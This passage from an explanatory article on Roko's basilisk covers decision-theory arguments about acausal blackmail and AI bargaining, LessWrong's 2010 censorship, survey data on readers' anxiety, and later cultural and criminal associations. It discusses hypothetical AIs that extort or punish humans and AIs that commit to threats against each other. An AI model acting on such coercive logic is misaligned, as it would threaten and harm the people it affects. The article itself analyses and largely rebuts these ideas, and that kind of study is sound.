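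All this assumes that the threatener can predict the odds and cares about them. If it has committed to the threat regardless of the odds, the target still loses, though less than it would by always refusing. Wei Dai, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer to one game into a decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed that a structural problem remained. He said he had been describing what a solution should look like and could not yet derive one from first principles.

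### Disagreement about what is fair

Yudkowsky's rule requires a standard for a fair split. Economists define a fair split in several ways, and the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example disagree over two well-known ones. The Nash solution picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. If A and B are dividing $10 and B has no use for more than $5, the Nash solution gives them $5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A $6.67 and B $3.33, two-thirds of each side's maximum. If A asks for $6.67 in good faith and B follows Yudkowsky's rule using the Nash split, B rejects the offer slightly more than a quarter of the time, and then both get nothing.

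The same difficulty affects any definition of a threat. One test is whether the target ends up worse off than if the other party had left him alone. By this test, the driver who rescues a man from the desert is making an offer and the mechanical blackmailer is making a threat. But a demand for $6 out of $10 leaves the responder $4 better off than if there had been no game, so it also counts as an offer. Compared with an even split, it is an attempt to extract $1 by threatening to destroy the rest. One LessWrong commenter, who insisted that offers and threats are different in kind, made an exception for this situation, saying that negotiation and extortion are the same thing when two sides are dividing a joint gain. An agent that resolves to accept trades and ignore blackmail therefore still has to decide when hard bargaining becomes blackmail.

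DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argued that a policy of fair demands would prevent conflict only if nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopted it, or if the others chose their best response to it. DiGiovanni doubts that either condition would hold. Two agents may accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence and take different shortcuts, so one agent's choice to be fair need not determine the other's. An agent also cannot count on others to adapt to it while it refuses to adapt to them, because they may refuse for the same reason.

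Yudkowsky had also suggested a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to reach agreement. Each lists compromises that get steadily worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, until the two lists meet. Neither gains by exaggerating, and both avoid a fight. DiGiovanni imagines a friendly AI offering this procedure to Clippy, an AI with other goals. Clippy declines because it is confident that the friendly AI will back down anyway, and because it expects that if it accepts, the friendly AI will have less to fear from conflict and will ask for more. The friendly AI could promise not to ask for more, but Clippy would then have to verify what the friendly AI would have demanded in circumstances that never arose.

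In the comments, a reader suggested that an agent might read another's source code, see that it will never accept a high demand, and make a lower one. DiGiovanni answered that the other agent can reason the same way about committing to a high demand. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and disputes only that decision theory guarantees this.

Martín Soto made a related case in 2024 against relying on updatelessness, the feature of UDT that supports refusal. In a game of Chicken, an agent can avoid a crash by waiting to learn what its opponent will do and then choosing the best response, but an opponent who foresees this will drive straight. The agent can prevent this exploitation by settling its policy from its initial beliefs and ignoring what it later learns about the opponent, but if both agents do this and each expects the other to yield, they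 crash. Soto argued that no general rule determines which information an agent should act on, so it has to decide from its starting beliefs, which may differ from those of other agents.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, since it can learn anything and still act as its earlier self would have wished. Soto agreed but said the problem is what the earlier self would have wished. Greater intelligence may not solve this problem because the opponents become more intelligent too, just as a better Go player finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself.

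Soto and DiGiovanni describe the risk that two capable agents, each with real power over the other, will commit to incompatible policies. A human is not in this position with respect to an imagined AI.

### Whether any of this applies to people

According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a guide for people with that worry, LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user worried about it roughly once a month. The guide says acausal extortion does not work on humans, largely because, as Yudkowsky argued in 2014, nobody knows enough about a future AI to become a target. It adds that even if some edge case were risky, thinking about it further would be the wrong response.

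On 26 April 2026, a LessWrong user called Horosphere posted an essay arguing that the basilisk might work on humans after all, a few months after asking for one clear argument that would settle the matter. Readers voted the essay down to −8, and Horosphere has since withdrawn many of the comments from the discussion. Horosphere complained in the essay that people on LessWrong agree that the threat fails but give different reasons. This is true, but it doesn't make the threat more plausible. The threat works only if every step holds, so people can reject it at different steps and all be right.

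One answer to the original question was that no fact settles in advance whether acausal extortion works, because people settle it by how they respond. They create an incentive to extort them only if they act on thoughts of such threats. Horosphere asked whether a person can always ignore these thoughts, since people cannot rewrite their own code, and someone who has already worried about the threat may feel that it is too late to precommit.

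But the case for refusal never required an earlier commitment, as Retro Blackmail showed. If a person's choices are linked to a distant AI's prediction as the threat requires, refusing works through the same link, whenever she decides to refuse and however anxious she was before. If they are not linked, the AI has nothing to gain by punishing her. In either case, she doesn't need to be certain beforehand that she will refuse, because what matters is whether she does.

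A threatener might still adopt one policy for everyone, punishing refusers because enough other people comply. This would be a poor policy for an AI that could tell people apart, since it would waste resources punishing those the threat could never have moved. If the AI couldn't tell them apart, it would lack the detailed predictions that were supposed to replace a message. Another reply in the discussion was that few people devote much time or money to pleasing an imagined extorter, so the extorter has little to gain.

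Nobody knows what such an extorter would want, either. Two possible AIs might each punish people for having helped the other. Horosphere thought the simplest threat was still the most likely, because almost any AI would want to exist. But that is equally true of every possible AI, and making one more likely makes others less likely, so the premise does not tell anyone what to do.

A commenter on the guide agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably fails, but worried about what happens after advanced AI exists, when the limits of human knowledge no longer protect anyone. In the discussion of commitment races, another participant pointed out that people often give in to threats, including bluffs, and that AIs which learned from people or deferred to them might be no better at refusing. Kokotajlo shared the worry but thought the human record was less bleak than it looked. He wrote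 that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it.

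## How the episode became a reputational liability, 2010 to 2026

LessWrong's handling of Roko's post made acausal blackmail far more famous than any of these arguments did. In the comment where he first proposed ignoring all such blackmail, Yudkowsky also called Roko an idiot, wrote several sentences in capitals and announced that he was banning the post. He did not want it to give people "horrible nightmares". He also did not want to give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail against anyone who thought about them in enough detail, though he doubted that anyone knew enough to think about them in that much detail.

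According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion under it within four hours. He left a notice saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would be reason enough to remove it even if everything in it were false, "which is hopefully the case". Roko deleted his other posts and left the site.

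The ban lasted until October 2015. Moderators removed comments on the subject, and members who wanted to discuss it resorted to hints. One user tried to end the censorship by threatening to email right-wing bloggers each time a post disappeared, in the hope of getting some harmful regulation passed. Yudkowsky did not give in, which was consistent with his theory.

### Yudkowsky's explanation

In 2014, Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He had been shocked that Roko thought he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture people for thinking it, and promptly put it on the public internet. Yudkowsky said he had never believed that Roko's version worked, but it resembled a large class of other ideas, and he feared that some variant he had not thought of might work. He thought none of these ideas could do readers any good, so there was nothing to gain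 by spreading them and it hardly mattered how likely they were to be true.

He compared the post to the deadly image in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", the source of this sense of "basilisk". In the story, the villains paint the image on walls and the good characters try to erase it.

This explanation fits what he wrote in 2010 fairly well, since even then he doubted that anyone could meet the conditions for being blackmailed. But he admitted he hadn't made clear that he did not think Roko was right. When a moderator deletes an argument for being dangerous, people are likely to suppose that he half believes it.

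His reasoning also did not account for the harm deletion caused. The deleted discussions consisted mostly of counterarguments, as RationalWiki points out, so people who were already worried lost the easiest way to find out why the threat fails.

### From RationalWiki to Slate

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki's article about LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that LessWrong had to censor it to protect its readers' sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." According to LessWrong, the editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. Members could not easily correct it on their own forum because the ban covered explaining Roko's argument and why they disagreed with it. The passage grew into a separate article, which remained the main source on the incident for several years. Its editors struggled to follow Roko's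 reasoning and mistook his criticism of Yudkowsky's plans for an attempt to promote them.

Other sites spread the story. On 15 June 2014 a MetaFilter post, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), repeated RationalWiki's sentences about readers in "serious psychological distress" and about posters trying to erase evidence of themselves so that no future AI could copy them. A month later Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which brought the story to a much wider audience.

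Auerbach correctly wrote that Yudkowsky censored the basilisk because he thought the idea dangerous, not because he expected such an AI to exist. Yudkowsky said something close to this a few weeks later. But Auerbach also wrote that at least some members believed everything the threat required, and he quoted a friend who called belief in it a "referendum on autism". According to LessWrong, neither Slate nor the outlets that repeated the claim offered any evidence that members believed this, beyond the moderation itself.

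Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* appeared in October 2015, when the ban ended. He pointed out that most commenters on Roko's post had rejected its argument, and that Roko had offered it as a reason not to build the AI, never as a reason to donate. He complained that RationalWiki called the basilisk "an argument used" to win support or money without giving an example of anyone using it that way. Other sites then copied the claim, and Business Insider told its readers that the moral was to help the robots or die. Bensinger argued that using a bad argument to extort money is a much more serious charge than owning a blog where someone once posted a bad argument.

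He blamed outsiders in part, but wrote that a "big part" of the blame lay with LessWrong's own moderation, which had left people to piece events together from rumours and fragments of old threads.

RationalWiki's later text is more careful than its first. It acknowledges that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky thinks the basilisk is real, but objects that they accept "almost all of the premises that add up to it". The objection has some merit, but Yudkowsky rejected two premises the threat requires: that a human can predict a particular AI well enough to become its target, and that the AI would gain by punishing people.

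*Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* (2020), a post on Freethought Blogs, still recommended RationalWiki as "the definitive source on the subject", while admitting that it was unclear how seriously LessWrong had taken the idea.

### How many people were frightened

A July 2026 blog post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, quotes a critic repeating a claim from Slate. Slate reported that Yudkowsky said Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. The surviving record supports less than that. Roko mentioned one person with nightmares, an anonymous member of the Singularity Institute (as MIRI was then called), but he did so in his original post, so the post cannot have caused them. Yudkowsky wrote of damage to "at least some readers" but gave no number or details. Slate appears to have combined the two statements.

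Some people were upset. RationalWiki's editors received emails from distressed LessWrong readers who had nowhere else to ask for help. Roko returned a few months after leaving and said he wished he had never learned any of these ideas. He put the probability of harm at about 1 in 500. By 2020 he was comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case God punishes unbelief. He said the same objection defeats both, because there are many possible gods, and many possible AIs, with opposite demands. Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of MIRI, said in 2013 that people were "foolish" not to take the basilisk seriously. But the LessWrong user Gwern reported that only a few members seemed to take it very seriously, and found it funny that outsiders who knew no such people were so sure who was affected.

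The best figures come from a survey of current and former LessWrong readers, the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. Of the 1,469 people who answered a question about whether Roko's argument was correct, 72% said no, 5% said yes, and 23% said yes but thought its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. Most people in the last two groups did not think the argument gave anyone a reason to act, but a critic could add the groups together and report that more than a quarter accepted it. Even the 5% is doubtful, since eight of those 75 people had also said they did not know what the basilisk was, and only about half of the 75 thought such ideas were dangerous because of decision theory.

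About a fifth of respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, though more than half of that group said they worried about everything. The survey also included a question about the longest time respondents had spent worrying about it.

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47% |
| Up to an hour | 711 | 47% |
| A day to a week | 80 | 5% |
| A month or more | 13 | 1% |

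The analysis reports that 93.8% of worriers stopped within an hour, but that figure includes people who had never worried. Without them, it is 711 out of 804, or 88%. The question probably still overstates the distress, because 804 people gave a length of time but only 331 had reported any anxiety. Auerbach's friend was mostly wrong about autism, which made anxiety about the basilisk more likely, but by much less than anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder did.

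The survey was voluntary and took place six years after the post, so it cannot show how people felt in 2010 or count anyone who had left in distress. Its results make it hard to believe that the community as a whole feared the basilisk. But 13 respondents had worried for a month or more, six of them for at least nine months, which is consistent with the few anxious newcomers who still contact LessWrong's moderators.

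The survey also bears on the accusation about money. People who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to donate to MIRI, as were people who had only worried about it. But the believers gave about $6,600 in all, roughly 5% of the total and no more than their share of respondents, and the most common gift among the worriers was $10. Anyone who thought an AI would torture them for giving less than everything would very likely have given more than $10. More likely, people prone to worry about the basilisk tend to worry about AI in general, and donate for that reason.

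### Religion, celebrity and crime

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a paper in the journal *Implicit Religion*, the anthropologist Beth Singler traces the basilisk's debt to older religious arguments. Singler treats the expectation of a superintelligence with its own purposes as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that work like religious ones although the people who hold them may not think of them as religious. The basilisk does resemble Pascal's wager, as Roko came to accept. But unlike Pascal, who wanted his readers to believe in God, Roko wanted his to make sure that the god in question never came into existence. Singler's reading concerns how people relate to the idea, not whether acausal threats can work.

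By 2018 the basilisk had become a celebrity story. The Conversation reported that Elon Musk had thought of a pun on "Rococo" and "Roko's basilisk", looked it up, and found that the musician Grimes had already used it in a 2015 video for a character called Rococo Basilisk. He wrote to her, and they soon appeared as a couple at the Met Gala. Retellings like this one described an all-powerful AI that punishes anyone who failed to help it, but left out the AI's good intentions and Roko's conclusion. In the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, a character goes to work on an AI because he is afraid of being punished.

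A later and much darker association was with the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the rationalist community around LessWrong. Beam (2025), in *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I.*, a New York Times article, described the group's leader, Ziz LaSota, who had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 and joined that community. Six people had died in violence connected with the group, including two of its members. Prosecutors suggested that LaSota was the force behind the violence, but as of July 2025 they had not charged her with carrying out any of the killings, and her lawyer in one of the cases said she was innocent of the charges there.

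Beam reported that LaSota "could not stop thinking about the basilisk". LaSota had written on her blog that she came to believe "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her for as long as the universe lasted if she kept trying to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's threat, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little to save the world. Her account is good evidence of what she feared at one time, but very weak evidence about why anyone died. Beam wrote that the killings seemed to stem less from ideology than from revenge and mental health problems.

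Beam also mentioned an obscure, unnamed rationalist theory that LaSota took to mean one should never back down from a confrontation. If he meant the theory behind refusing blackmail, she had misread it, because the agent Yudkowsky and Soares describe gives in whenever paying is the better policy.

Later accounts drew a stronger link than Beam had. Futurism's *Dark Beginnings* called LaSota "obsessed" with the basilisk. In November 2026, Quillette promoted *Zizians* (Kay, 2026), a review of Andy Ngo's book on the group, with the claim that LaSota had turned AI doom and the basilisk "into a cult tied to eight deaths". Rationalists disagreed about how much responsibility their community bore. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality and knew LaSota, told Beam that expecting AI to bring either utopia or extinction was already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".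 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it slightly more likely than not that LaSota would have led some other cult if she had never come across rationalism.

By 2026 critics were also using the basilisk as shorthand for what AI developers believe. In September, Albert Burneko brought it up in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), after two engineers at the AI company Anthropic posted that AI might kill everyone. One of them had quit, but Burneko observed that most people who make such predictions keep building the technology. He thought they wanted the public to accept AI as inevitable, and called the basilisk an "evil enticement" to give up on human choice.

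The complaint that developers keep working on something they think could kill everyone is serious, and it doesn't depend on the basilisk. The engineers had written about extinction, and nothing Burneko quotes suggests they feared punishment for failing to build an AI. Burneko's own position, that people can decide together not to build such a machine, is much the same as the one Roko reached in 2010.

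### Suppression, silence and strangeness

People usually cite the affair as a case of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. A commenter under Bensinger's post pointed out that nobody hears about censorship that works, so one famous failure can't show that suppression usually fails. The commenter said that moderators of a large Reddit forum on technology had a program that removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed.

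The episode shows the danger of suppressing something noisily. Yudkowsky publicly denounced the post at length and then removed it. Bensinger argued that this made no sense whether or not the threat was real. If someone might have repaired Roko's argument, he reasoned, Yudkowsky should not have made a public example of it, and if nobody could, a continuing ban was a poor way to teach people to handle real hazards with care. *Information Hazards*, a paper quoted on LessWrong, advises that "in many cases, the best response is no response". The forum's readers already handled most far-fetched posts this way, by voting them down and ignoring them, as they did with Horosphere's essay in 2026. But silence can also do harm, because people who are already frightened need someone to explain why the threat fails.

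LessWrong draws another lesson from Peter Hurford, who argued that people have a limited number of "weirdness points" to spend. Advocating veganism, anarchism or mind-body dualism is hard enough on its own, and anyone who argues for all three will seem prone to strange beliefs in general. The basilisk combined superintelligent AI, a new decision theory and trade without contact, and people who met these ideas all at once in a story about a forbidden post could easily dismiss them all. About 17% of the survey's respondents considered such thought experiments dangerous because they make everyone involved look foolish, four times as many as saw only a danger from decision theory.

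Ozy Frantz disagreed with Hurford's advice. Frantz argued that a writer who says conventional things for years and then passionately argues that insect suffering matters will seem to have suddenly gone mad, while one who is openly strange from the start attracts readers who are willing to consider new ideas. Who is right probably depends on the audience. In LessWrong's case, the basilisk may have put off conventional computer scientists while attracting people who like unorthodox ideas. It did harm even among the second group. One complaint in the discussion of the survey was that a fixation on the basilisk's ridiculousness had kept most people, inside and outside LessWrong, from thinking about more plausible forms of acausal trade.
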